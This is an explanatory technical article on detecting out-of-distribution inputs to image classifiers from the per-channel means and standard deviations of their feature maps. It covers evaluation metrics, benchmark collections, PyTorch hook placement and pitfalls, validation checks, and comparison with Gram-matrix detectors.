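# Anomaly scoring from channel means and standard deviations of a neural network's feature maps

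## What the method detects and how detectors are judged

Anomaly scoring from channel statistics is an out-of-distribution detection technique: it detects inputs that differ from a neural network's training data. An input is in-distribution, or normal, if it comes from the same distribution as the data used to build the network and the detector. Otherwise, it is out-of-distribution, or anomalous. The detector computes one number per input, the anomaly score. When the score is high, the system can set aside the network's answer and pass the case to a person.

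Detectors are needed because an ordinary image classifier assigns every input to one of its training classes. Its last step, the softmax, converts one raw number per class into probabilities that sum to one across those classes. If a classifier of skin lesions receives a photograph of healthy skin, it will still rank one lesion type highest, often with most of the probability. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, point out that softmax confidence can be high for any input far from the boundary between classes, however little it resembles the training data. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, use the term silent failure for cases in the clinic where the model misclassifies an unfamiliar scan and its output gives the doctor no warning.

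Hong and colleagues also distinguish out-of-distribution detection from two related problems. In medical imaging, "anomaly detection" mostly means finding disease by comparison with healthy scans, which is a main task rather than a check on another model. Uncertainty estimation overlaps with out-of-distribution detection, but a model can also be uncertain about a normal image, for instance because two classes look alike. "Anomaly" here means an input that falls outside the network's training distribution, whatever it shows.

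### Layers, channels and feature maps

A convolutional network passes an image through a chain of layers, each with many channels. Each channel applies a small filter at every position of the layer's input and produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are large where the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers produce fine grids that respond to edges and textures, while later layers produce coarser grids that respond to parts of objects. ResNet-18, a small classifier common in benchmarks, has four stages that end with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so collecting the feature maps at the end of every stage gives 960 per image.

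Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard range. For an activation z it computes

γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. In use, they are fixed running averages collected during training. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the usual update: each new average is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the current batch's value.

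These stored averages already describe normal data, and Dong and colleagues use the stored means this way. The stored variances are harder to use because they combine the spread inside each feature map with the spread between images. The variance over all positions and images equals the average within-map variance plus the variance of the maps' means. To measure how unusual one image's mean is, a detector needs only the second term, so it still has to process a set of normal images to estimate that term.

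The network applies the same averages to every input. According to *ReAct* (2021), this is one of the basic causes of overconfidence, because averages from normal data can push the activations of an anomalous input abnormally high. As a thought experiment, *ReAct* substituted averages computed on a batch of anomalies, and the activations returned to a nearly constant mean and spread. The mismatch is useful for a detector because it can be measured in the feature maps.

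*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) divides detectors into "mutators", which alter or retrain the network, and "observers", which leave its structure and weights alone and model the features it produces. Observers are more commonly called post-hoc detectors. They don't affect the network's accuracy on its original task, but they add some computation and memory for each input. Channel-statistics scoring is a post-hoc method, and fitting it requires only normal data.

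### Near and far anomalies

Near anomalies closely resemble normal data, while far anomalies plainly do not. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten everyday classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Dong and colleagues give CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other everyday things, as an example of near anomalies, and SVHN, which has images of house numbers, as an example of far ones.

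Benchmarks differ in how they separate near anomalies from far ones. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which is widely used, classifies a test set as near if only the classes are new (a semantic shift) and far if the images also look obviously different (a covariate shift). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps image content as the criterion for CIFAR. For ImageNet-1k, where the thousand classes make it unclear what counts as a "similar" object, it groups test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Far anomalies on ImageNet-1k are therefore easier more or less by definition, and it would be a mistake to treat the performance gap between near and far anomalies as a finding about detectors.

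A familiar object can also appear in an unfamiliar condition. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is a known class. Feature-map statistics don't make this distinction, so blur may raise the score by changing the activations, whether or not the class is new. All current approaches had significant trouble when the benchmark required them to accept such images as normal. Whether an alarm on the blurry dog is an error depends on whether the operator wants to detect only new classes or also changes in image condition.

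### AUROC and FPR95 on ten scores

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs. The five normal ones score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the five anomalies score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. With five anomalies and five normal inputs, there are 25 pairs to compare. The anomalies scoring 8, 9 and 10 each outscore all five normal inputs, and those scoring 5 and 6 each outscore four. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 92%. Chance level is 50%.

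FPR95 is the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs through. With only five normal inputs, letting at least 95% through means letting all five through, so the threshold has to be just above 7. The anomalies that score 5 and 6 then pass as normal, and FPR95 is 40%. On a test set of thousands, the same rule flags the highest-scoring 5% of normal inputs, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

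AUROC and the miss rate at a fixed threshold can give very different impressions of the same detector. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a detector that also works on a frozen network but uses its output probabilities instead of its feature maps. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, ODIN's AUROC was 99.1% against Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects) and 89.9% against SVHN (photographs of house numbers). An AUROC of 89.9% looks respectable, but at the threshold that passed 95% of normal images, ODIN missed 50.9% of the SVHN images, compared with 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet images. SVHN images are usually classed as far anomalies, so far anomalies are not always easy to detect.

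Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object to setting a separate threshold for each collection of anomalies. A deployed system has one threshold, and the anomalies it will encounter aren't known in advance. FPR95 as defined above avoids this problem because its threshold depends only on normal data.

FPR@95 does not always refer to the same quantity, because "false positive" depends on which class is called positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), who introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat normal inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat anomalies as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. On the ten scores, catching all five anomalies means flagging everything from 5 upwards, which includes the normal input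 at 7, so the figure is 20% instead of 40%. AUROC is 92% under either convention, as long as the positive class is the one with the higher scores.

This confusion also affects OpenOOD, the main benchmark. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list its first version among the works that count normal inputs as positive, so FPR@95 in that version and FPR@95 in version 1.5 are different metrics. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes a threshold that retains 95% of normal inputs, but its code builds on the OpenOOD framework, so its FPR95 figures could follow either convention.

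Other papers report one minus FPR95, which is the share of anomalies detected when false alarms are fixed at 5%. Higher is better, and the value in the example is 60%. Lee and colleagues call this quantity "TNR at TPR 95%" because they treat normal inputs as positive. Haroush and colleagues treat anomalies as positive and call it "TPR95".

### The procedure in five steps

1. Read. Run the input through the frozen network and record the feature maps at the chosen hook points, the exact places in the computation where the detector takes its activations.
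2. Pool. Reduce each feature map to two numbers: the spatial mean m, which is the average activation over all positions, and the spatial standard deviation s, which is the square root of the average squared difference from m. The 960 maps of the ResNet-18 example become 1,920 pooled statistics.
3. Fit. Do the same for a set of normal inputs. For each pooled statistic, compute its mean μ and standard deviation σ across those inputs. This is a diagonal Gaussian: every statistic gets its own bell curve, and the model ignores correlations between them.
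4. Score. For a new input, convert each statistic v to a z-score, (v − μ)/σ, and add up the squares within each layer. The sum is the layer score, a squared Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance matrix. Then combine the layer scores into one.
5. Threshold. Compute the score for held-out normal data, inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the Gaussians. Put the alarm at the level that only a tolerable share of them exceeds, say 5%.

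The fourth step squares each deviation, so it counts the same in either direction. This is sensible because studies have reported deviations in both directions. *ReAct* found abnormally high activations on anomalies, while *DAVIS* (2026) found that channel means, standard deviations and maxima were lower for anomalies in most feature dimensions. Haroush and colleagues likewise use a two-sided test for each channel because outliers can appear in both tails.

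The parts of this method were in use before they were combined. In 2018 Lee and colleagues fitted Gaussians to averaged features at several layers, with a separate mean for each class and a full covariance matrix. Quintanilha and colleagues soon worked with the mean and standard deviation of each feature map. In 2021 Haroush and colleagues reduced each channel to a single number and compared it with the empirical distribution of normal data, without assuming a Gaussian. Dong and colleagues collected spatial means from every layer but passed them to a small trained classifier. PRISM, the 2026 detector of Krumpl and colleagues, joins spatial means from shallow to deep layers into one vector before fitting a model with class means and a full covariance matrix. Few studies test the exact five-step method, and most of the evidence about it comes from related methods like these.

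### The standard test collections

A test collection pairs a set of normal images with several sets of anomalies. Researchers often report results on four groups of collections: the CIFAR and ImageNet-1k tests from OpenOOD, the medical tests in OpenMIBOOD, and ICONIC-444, which comes from industrial inspection.

| Normal data | Near anomalies | Far anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (OpenOOD) | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST and SVHN (digits), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
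| CIFAR-100 (OpenOOD) | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | the same four sets |
| ImageNet-1k (OpenOOD) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| MIDOG, tissue slides (OpenMIBOOD) | other domains within MIDOG | CCAgT, FNAC 2019 |
| PhaKIR, endoscopic video (OpenMIBOOD) | Cholec80, EndoSeg15, EndoSeg18 | Kvasir, CATARACTS |
| OASIS-3, brain MRI (OpenMIBOOD) | ATLAS, BraTS, OASIS-CT | MDS-Heart, CHAOS |
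| Almond, wheat, kernels or food-grade items (ICONIC-444) | other food | non-food objects |

ICONIC-444 has a third grade, called extreme, for images from an unrelated domain, such as landscapes shown to a network that inspects almonds. Krumpl and colleagues added comparable sets to the other collections and found that, in some settings, several detectors based on the network's raw outputs did worse on these sets than on less extreme ones.

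Overlap between the normal and anomalous sets can spoil such a test. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with CIFAR classes. For validation, they set aside 1,000 normal images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet-1k, along with anomalies from categories absent from the final test. Earlier papers had often tuned their detectors on the test anomalies, which inflates the results. The newest of these tests, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), takes its images from the ImageNet-1k validation set and specifies an "ID-anchored" FPR@95 threshold, which is tied to the in-distribution data.

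## Choosing hook points and checking that they work

A hook that captures the wrong activations usually raises no error. The detector still produces scores, and the scores may even separate far anomalies, so the mistake can survive into deployment. It helps to know exactly which tensor each hook point delivers. (A tensor is an array of numbers. For a batch of images, a convolutional layer's tensor has four dimensions: image, channel, height and width.)

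### How a forward hook captures a tensor

PyTorch, a neural network library, builds a network out of modules, each with a `forward` method that computes its output from its input. A forward hook is a function that the user attaches to a module. According to PyTorch's reference page *Module*, the library runs the hook every time `forward` has computed an output, and passes it the module, the inputs and the output. A pre-hook runs just before `forward` and receives only the module and the inputs. Attaching either kind returns a handle, whose `remove()` method detaches the hook.

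PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) explains that a hook receives a module's inputs in a tuple, even when there is only one, but receives its outputs unwrapped. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the module's output (or, for a pre-hook, its input) for the rest of the pass, so a hook that only measures must return nothing. A one-line Python function can easily return a value by accident. For example, a dictionary's `setdefault` method both stores a tensor and returns whatever was stored first, so a hook that returns its result replaces every later batch's activations with the first batch's.

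PyTorch runs a module's hooks only when the code calls the module directly, as in `self.block(x)`. If the code calls `self.block.forward(x)` instead, PyTorch silently skips that block's hooks.

The following sketch reads the input of every batch normalisation layer and pools it on the spot:

```
records = {}                          # empty this before each batch

def make_hook(name):
    def hook(module, args):           # a pre-hook
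        x = args[0]                   # image, channel, height, width
        m = x.mean(dim=(2, 3))
        s = x.std(dim=(2, 3), correction=0)
        records.setdefault(name, []).append((m, s))
    return hook                       # hook itself returns nothing

model.eval()
handles = []
for name, module in model.named_modules():
    if isinstance(module, BatchNorm2d):
        handles.append(module.register_forward_pre_hook(make_hook(name)))

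with no_grad():
    model(images)

for h in handles:
    h.remove()
```

Setting `correction=0` divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of positions, as in the definition of s. The hook keeps a list for each module, so a second call to the module adds an entry, whereas a plain assignment would overwrite the first.

### The candidate places in one residual block

ResNets consist of residual blocks, which add their input to their output. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the basic block in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, runs these operations in order: convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, convolution, batch normalisation, addition of the block's input, ReLU. The ReLU replaces every negative activation with zero. A hook can read five different tensors from the block.

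| Place | How to read it | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution output, which is also the batch-normalisation input | pre-hook on `bn1` or `bn2` | positive and negative, on the convolution's own scale |
| Batch-normalisation output | hook on `bn1` or `bn2`, pooled at once | positive and negative, rescaled |
| After the first ReLU | pre-hook on `conv2` | zero or positive |
| After the residual addition | pre-hook on `relu`, second call | positive and negative, mixed with the block's input |
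| Block output | hook on the whole block | zero or positive, mixed with the block's input |

The anomaly score is almost the same whether the hook reads the input or the output of batch normalisation. After training, the layer multiplies each channel by a constant a = γ/√(σ² + ε) and adds another constant. This changes the spatial mean in the same way and multiplies the spatial standard deviation by |a|. The detector then fits its own mean and standard deviation to these statistics, so the constants cancel in the z-scores. Suppose the spatial means of normal images average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A new image with a spatial mean of 5 then has a z-score of 5. If batch normalisation subtracts 2, multiplies by 0.25 and adds 0.1, the normal average becomes 0.1, the standard deviation 0.15 and the new image's mean 0.85, so the z-score is still 5. A negative a reverses the sign of the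 spatial mean's z-score, but squaring the z-score removes the difference.

The exception is a channel with γ near zero. Its batch-normalisation output is practically constant, so the rest of the network gets practically no information from it, but its input still varies and contributes to a score computed there. The choice between input and output also matters for detectors that don't rescale each channel, because it changes how much each channel counts.

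A ReLU sets negative activations to zero, which changes the channel statistics in a way that later rescaling can't undo. For example, the four-position feature maps (−3, −1, 1, 3) and (−6, −2, 1, 3) have spatial means of 0 and −1 and standard deviations of about 2.2 and 3.4. After the ReLU, both maps are (0, 0, 1, 3), with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. If an anomaly differs from normal images only in how negative its activations are, these statistics can't reveal it after the ReLU. A channel whose filter rarely matches anything also has a mean at or just above zero for most images and a long tail of higher values, which a bell curve describes badly. However, the next layer uses the activations after the ReLU, so a hook there ignores variation that can't affect the network's output.

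The residual addition combines the features a block has computed with the block's input. The mean of the sum is the sum of the two means, so a rise of 2 in one and a fall of 2 in the other cancel out. The standard deviation of the sum depends on the two standard deviations and on how the two maps correlate across spatial positions. In most blocks the added input is the previous block's output, so the outputs of neighbouring blocks share much of their content. Hooking all of these outputs and adding up their layer scores counts some deviations more than once.

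The batch-normalisation input is the easiest of the five to verify, because the network stores an average to compare it with. In torchvision's ResNet-18, it also yields 9,600 pooled statistics from the 4,800 channels of the 20 batch-normalisation layers, five times as many as the four stage outputs yield.

### What published detectors hook

The most inclusive choice is to hook every convolution and every dense layer. A dense layer connects each unit to every input and has no spatial grid, so each unit's "spatial mean" is its activation and its spatial standard deviation is zero. Dong and colleagues leave dense layers out. On VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers, three dense layers and no batch normalisation, they read only the convolutions and ran through the CIFAR-10 training set once to compute the averages that batch normalisation would otherwise have stored. On networks with batch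 normalisation, they subtract the stored running mean, which describes the input to the batch-normalisation layer, so their detector has to read that input.

The lack of batch normalisation did no visible harm. Dong and colleagues trained their small classifier with CIFAR-100 as the known anomalies and tested it on four other datasets. AUROC was between 98.9% and 99.9% on VGG-19, and between 98.5% and 99.2% on ResNet-34. Their detector uses the same spatial means as the five-step method, but it learns from anomalies and uses no Gaussian. The results are therefore evidence that the tensors contain a usable signal, but they reveal little about how well a diagonal Gaussian would extract it.

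PRISM, by Krumpl and colleagues, takes features from far fewer places. For ResNets and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it uses the final output of each of the four stages. Transformers generally don't have stages of that kind. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and represents each as a token, a vector with one value per channel, which is then updated by a series of blocks. PRISM uses every second block, which gives seven sets of features for the ViT and five for Swin-T, and it uses all seven blocks of a compact transformer. It averages each channel over the tokens instead of over spatial positions, as Dong and colleagues do with their ViT. Many ViTs also have an extra token that represents the whole image. Including it in the average makes little difference, as long as the same choice is made in fitting and in use.

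With these evenly spaced hook points, PRISM's average AUROC on ICONIC-444 was 96.6% on ResNet-18, 95.8% on ConvNeXt and 94.7% on the compact transformer. The scheme therefore works across architectures, at least for a detector with class means and a full covariance matrix. In a ResNet, PRISM reads after the ReLU and Dong and colleagues read before it, but the two detectors differ in too many other ways for their results to show which position is better.

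The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector in PyTorch-OOD, a library of out-of-distribution detectors, avoids hooks by having the user split the network into a chain of segments. The code in PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mmahalanobis* runs the network from the start up to segment 1, again from the start up to segment 2, and so on, averaging the feature map at the end of each run. Five segments therefore take 15 segment runs instead of five, and according to a comment in the code, this "could be done more efficiently". One advantage of this method is that no later operation can overwrite the tensor.

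### Faults that raise no error

**In-place operations.** To save memory, torchvision's ReLU overwrites its input, and the residual addition (`out += identity`) overwrites `out`. If a hook stores only a reference to the tensor, these operations will change the stored values before the pass ends. In the basic block, a reference to the output of `bn1` ends up holding the values after the ReLU, and a reference to the output of `bn2` ends up holding the block's output. A detector that hooks both `bn2` and the block this way therefore uses the same numbers twice. Pooling inside the hook, as in the sketch, avoids the problem, and so does `clone()`. `detach()` doesn't, because the detached tensor still shares memory with the original.

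The basic block creates one ReLU module and calls it at two places, so a hook on that module records two different outputs. If the outputs are stored in a dictionary with one entry per module, the second overwrites the first. If they are collected in a list without regard to order, the statistics mix two distributions. Counting the hook's calls in one forward pass reveals the reuse. Checking shapes doesn't, because both outputs have the same number of channels and the same spatial size, and counting modules doesn't, because PyTorch lists a reused module only once.

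**Operations without a module.** Many networks apply the ReLU as a function, `F.relu(x)`, inside `forward`, so there is no module to attach a hook to and the operation doesn't appear in a list of the network's modules. A pre-hook on the next module often gets the same tensor. Torchvision can also trace the network's computation and return the values at chosen points. As PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.feature_extraction* describes, `get_graph_node_names` lists the available points in order of execution, and `create_feature_extractor` builds a network that outputs the values at the chosen ones. Repeated calls get numbered names, so the two ReLUs of a block become `relu` and `relu_1`. A residual addition also has a name, such as `layer4.1.add` in PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection*.

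The extractor can't trace every network, and it deletes whatever the requested outputs don't need, including the classifier's final layer unless the user requests that too. It also returns tensors without copying them, so later in-place operations can overwrite them. If a user requests both `layer4.1.add` and the output of the same block from a standard ResNet, the extractor keeps the in-place ReLU between them, which overwrites the sum. Both results then hold the same numbers. Setting `inplace=False` on the ReLU modules beforehand prevents this.

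PyTorch modules start in training mode and stay there until `eval()` is called. Turning off gradients with `no_grad()` doesn't change the mode. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each image using the mean and variance of the current batch, so an image's statistics depend on the other images in the batch. Each forward pass also updates the running averages that the network uses in evaluation mode. By default, PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* gives each new batch a weight of 10% in these averages, ten times the weight in the update that Dong and colleagues quote. After 50 batches, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the original average is left. Evaluating a detector on 50 batches of anomalies in training mode therefore replaces nearly all of the network's stored statistics for normal data with statistics from the anomalies.

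A batch-norm layer created with `track_running_stats=False` uses the current batch's mean and variance even after `eval()`, because it stores no running averages.

Preprocessing can differ between fitting and deployment, because fitting code is often adapted from training code, with its random crops and flips, while the deployed system resizes images differently. If all deployed images differ from the fitting images, the false-alarm rate rises. The problem is harder to notice in a benchmark, because if only the anomalies are resized or colour-converted differently, the detector can score well by recognising that difference. Krumpl and colleagues use each benchmark's default preprocessing for all inputs. Some differences remain, because two-dimensional images have to be converted to greyscale copies before a network for brain scans can accept them.

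### A validation procedure

These tests need a trained network, some of its training images and a few minutes. They should come before any fitting and be repeated after every change of library version, hardware or image pipeline.

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Print the shape and number of calls for every hook | the documented shapes, one call per pass | reused module, hook registered twice, channels in the last dimension |
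| Compare the network's outputs before attaching hooks, with hooks, and after removal | identical | a hook that returns a value or edits a tensor |
| Process the same image file twice | identical statistics | random cropping, dropout |
| Process an image alone and within a batch | equal except for rounding | training mode, or layers that store no averages |
| Average the spatial means at each batch-normalisation input | close to the stored running mean | wrong hook point, different preprocessing |
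| List channels that never vary over the fitting images | few or none before a ReLU, possibly some after it | normal after a ReLU; before it, often an overwritten or empty tensor |

The shapes can be checked against torchvision's documentation, in which a ResNet-18 that receives a 224 × 224 image produces 64 maps of 56 × 56 at the end of the first stage and 256 maps of 14 × 14 at the end of the third. A global hook, registered with *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, is convenient for checking the call counts because it covers every module at once. PyTorch intends it only for debugging and profiling, so it should not stay in the deployed detector.

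The comparison of one image with a batch should use the deepest hook, because the first convolution comes before any batch normalisation and its output passes this test even when the network is in training mode. To check preprocessing as well, the operator can save a raw image file and its pooled statistics at the time of fitting, then later send the same file through the deployed system and compare the results.

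The running-mean test is the most informative of the six. All feature maps in a channel have the same size, so the average of their spatial means is the channel's overall mean, which batch normalisation stores. The two values won't match exactly, partly because the training images were randomly cropped and flipped. The network was also still changing during the last 22 training batches, which account for about 90% of the weight in the stored mean under PyTorch's default. Dividing the difference by the square root of the stored variance puts all channels on the same scale, and nearly all the results should be close to zero.

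If the averages of the channel means don't match the layer's stored running mean, the pattern of the mismatch usually points to the cause. If they match the layer's learned offset β instead, the hook is reading the output of batch normalisation. If no channel has a negative average, the hook is probably reading after a ReLU. If the first layer is already wrong, the pixels are on a different scale or the colour channels are in a different order from those used in training. The spatial standard deviations s can be checked in a similar way, since the average of s² plus the variance of the channel means m should be close to the stored variance.

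Channels that never vary need a separate list because their fitted standard deviation is zero and the z-score divides by it. They may still be useful. If a channel stayed at zero for 50,000 normal images and responds to a new one, something about that image is unusual. The list should record each channel and its constant value so that whoever sets up the scoring can decide how to handle it. Networks without batch normalisation, including most transformers, have no stored mean to compare with, so only the other five tests can be used on them.

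### Two controls

Once the Gaussians are fitted, scoring normal images with their pixels in random order tests the detector as a whole. The shuffled images should score far above the originals. A convolution is a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, so the spatial mean of its output depends almost entirely on the image's average colour, which shuffling doesn't change. The spatial means at the first convolution should therefore hardly move. The standard deviations there should change a great deal, because neighbouring pixels are similar in a photograph but not in a shuffled image, so a filter that responds to differences between neighbours now responds nearly everywhere. If the means shift as much as the standard deviations, the shuffled images were probably preprocessed differently from the originals.

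Dong and colleagues trained their classifier with shuffled images as stand-ins for anomalies. They cut each CIFAR image into 16 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rearranged the blocks. This is a milder test than shuffling individual pixels, because it preserves the textures inside each block and disrupts only the larger arrangement. High scores on scrambled images are still weak evidence that a detector will find real anomalies. In the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, the FeatNorm detector, which selects its layer using jigsaw-shuffled images, reached an average AUROC of 93.3% on the CIFAR-10 tests but only 36.0% on ICONIC-444, well below the 50% expected by chance.

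The other control replaces the trained network with an untrained, randomly initialized network of the same design. Dong and colleagues ran a version of this control with a ResNet-34. Their score was the absolute difference between each channel's mean and its stored running mean, averaged over all channels. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and batches of four images, the score separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 99.9%. An untrained ResNet-34 failed to separate them even with batches of eight. Like the five-step method, this score uses spatial means, but it works on batches, leaves out the standard deviations and doesn't divide by each channel's normal spread.

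The result is less clear than it looks, because a new batch normalisation layer in PyTorch starts with a running mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the untrained network kept those values, its score measured distance from zero rather than from normal data, which would have put it at a disadvantage however useful its random filters were. A fair control for the five-step method refits the Gaussians on the untrained network's own activations. The untrained network should then do worse than the trained one, but not necessarily as badly as chance. Random filters still respond to brightness, colour and contrast, which can be enough to distinguish many far anomalies from normal images. On near anomalies, where these differences are small, the AUROC should be close to 50%. If the untrained network does about as well as the trained one on some test set, the detector's success there doesn't depend on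 anything the network has learned, and the first explanation to rule out is a difference in preprocessing between the normal and anomalous images.

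## Reducing each feature map to a mean and a standard deviation

At the end of ResNet-18's first stage, a 224 × 224 image produces 200,704 activations, too many for a simple statistical model to handle. Pooling each of the stage's 64 channels into a mean and a standard deviation reduces them to 128 numbers.

Suppose a channel's feature map has n positions, with activations a₁ to aₙ. Its spatial mean and spatial standard deviation are

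m = (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n

s = √( ((a₁ − m)² + … + (aₙ − m)²) / n )

A layer with C channels therefore yields 2C pooled statistics, however large its feature maps are.

Two channels can have the same spatial mean but different standard deviations. Suppose each has four positions. The map (0, 0, 0, 4) has a strong response in one place, and the map (1, 1, 1, 1) has a weak response everywhere, but both have a mean of 1. In the first map, the squared differences from the mean are 1, 1, 1 and 9, which average 3, so the standard deviation s is √3, or about 1.73. In the second map, s is 0. Recording s as well as the mean therefore lets a detector distinguish a small, distinct object from a faint texture that covers the whole image, even when their means are equal.

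Many classifiers also discard this information. A ResNet averages each of its final feature maps before the output layer, a step known as global average pooling. Its penultimate features are therefore spatial means, and the output layer receives no separate measure of how much the values within each map vary.

### What the two numbers leave out

The mean and standard deviation don't depend on where in the map activations occur. For example, the maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4) have the same mean and standard deviation. This is mostly an advantage, because a dog on the left of a photograph is as normal as a dog on the right. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) summarise each channel because a detector that monitored every position would have far more values to model and would be too sensitive to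 shifts in the image. But the detector may miss a normal part in the wrong place, such as a component in the wrong corner of a circuit board.

This reduction also discards some of the shape of the distribution. The maps (0, 0, 4, 5) and (0, 1, 2, 6) both have a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of about 2.28, but the first has a maximum of 5 with 50% of its positions active, and the second has a maximum of 6 with 75% active.

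The largest loss is information about how channels relate to each other. Suppose one channel responds to wheels and another to car windows. Each channel's mean and standard deviation can be normal whether the two respond at the same positions or at different ones.

### Gram matrices and the relations between channels

A Gram matrix keeps those relations. It is the product FFᵀ, where each row of F is one of a layer's feature maps and each column is a position. The entry for channels c and d is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations.

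Each diagonal entry is the product of a channel with itself, which is the sum of its squared activations. The average square of any set of numbers is its squared mean plus its variance, so for n activations with mean m and standard deviation s, the entry equals n(m² + s²). For (0, 0, 0, 4), this is 4 × (1 + 3) = 16. The diagonal contains less information than m and s do separately, since (2, 2, 2, 2), with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0, also gives 16.

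Off the diagonal, the entry equals

n(m_c m_d + r s_c s_d)

where r is the correlation between the two maps across positions. Once the means and standard deviations are known, r is the only new information. If both channels have the map (0, 0, 0, 4), then r is 1 and the entry is 16. If the second channel has (4, 0, 0, 0) instead, r is −1/3 and the entry is 0, although neither channel's pooled statistics have changed. A layer with 512 channels has 130,816 such correlations.

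Sastry and Oore (2019) built a detector on these entries in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*. For each class, they record each entry's range on training images, and they score a new image by how far its entries fall outside the ranges for its predicted class. They also use "higher-order" Gram matrices, which raise every activation to a power p before the multiplication and take the p-th root afterwards, for p from 1 to 10. The diagonal of the p-th matrix holds each channel's 2p-th moment, which is based on the activations raised to the power 2p (Sastry and Oore, 2020, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*). High powers make the largest activations dominate. At p = 10, the diagonal entry is still 16 for (0, 0, 0, 4) but only about 4.6 for (2, 2, 2, 2).

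One experiment by Sastry and Oore comes close to the five-step method. Instead of using the ranges, they fitted a mean and variance to each entry, separately for each predicted class, and added up the squared z-scores. This is diagonal Gaussian scoring, but the features were still Gram entries rather than means and standard deviations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught an average of 86.6% of anomalies with the diagonal entries, 90.1% with the off-diagonal entries and 89.9% with the whole matrix, over 24 tests that excluded the pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The off-diagonal version used only the sum of each row. It therefore had one number per channel and power, the same as the diagonal version, so its advantage over that version doesn't come from having more features.

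The gain from using relations between channels varied widely around the average. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against Tiny ImageNet, the detection rate rose from 68.0% with diagonal entries to 84.2% with off-diagonal ones. The relations did not help with near anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, a ResNet detected 29.4% of anomalies with diagonal entries and 27.2% with off-diagonal ones. The benefit also depends on the scoring rule. With the original ranges, the average detection rates were 95.4% with diagonal entries and 95.6% with off-diagonal ones, so ignoring relations between channels made little difference.

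### Image size and very small maps

The standard deviation is informative only if a map has several positions, because a 1 × 1 map always has a standard deviation of 0. The final stage of torchvision's ResNet-18 produces maps 32 times smaller than the image in each direction. A 224 × 224 image therefore gives 7 × 7 maps, but a 32 × 32 CIFAR image gives 1 × 1 maps. ResNets adapted to CIFAR usually omit some of the early shrinking and end with 4 × 4 maps.

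Small maps also make s noisy. If the activations in a map were independent draws from a Gaussian, chance would make s vary by about 1/√(2(n − 1)) of its value. That is 1.3% for a 56 × 56 map, 10% for 7 × 7, 18% for 4 × 4 and about 40% for 2 × 2. Real activations resemble their neighbours, so the map contains fewer independent values and the noise is greater. A real change in s therefore has to be larger to stand out, but the noise doesn't cause extra false alarms because the Gaussian fitted to s already includes it.

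A mismatch in image size is more dangerous. Convolutional layers accept images of almost any size, and pooling always returns 2C numbers, so nothing fails visibly if the deployed images are larger or smaller than the ones used for fitting. The statistics change for at least two reasons:

- Under the same assumption of independence, the expected value of s² is (n − 1)/n times the variance of the activations, or 75% of it for a 2 × 2 map and 98% for a 7 × 7 map. This factor cancels in the z-scores only if n stays the same.
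- Convolutions usually pad the edges of their input with zeros, which distorts the activations along the border. The outermost ring is 7% of the positions in a 56 × 56 map but 49% in a 7 × 7 map.

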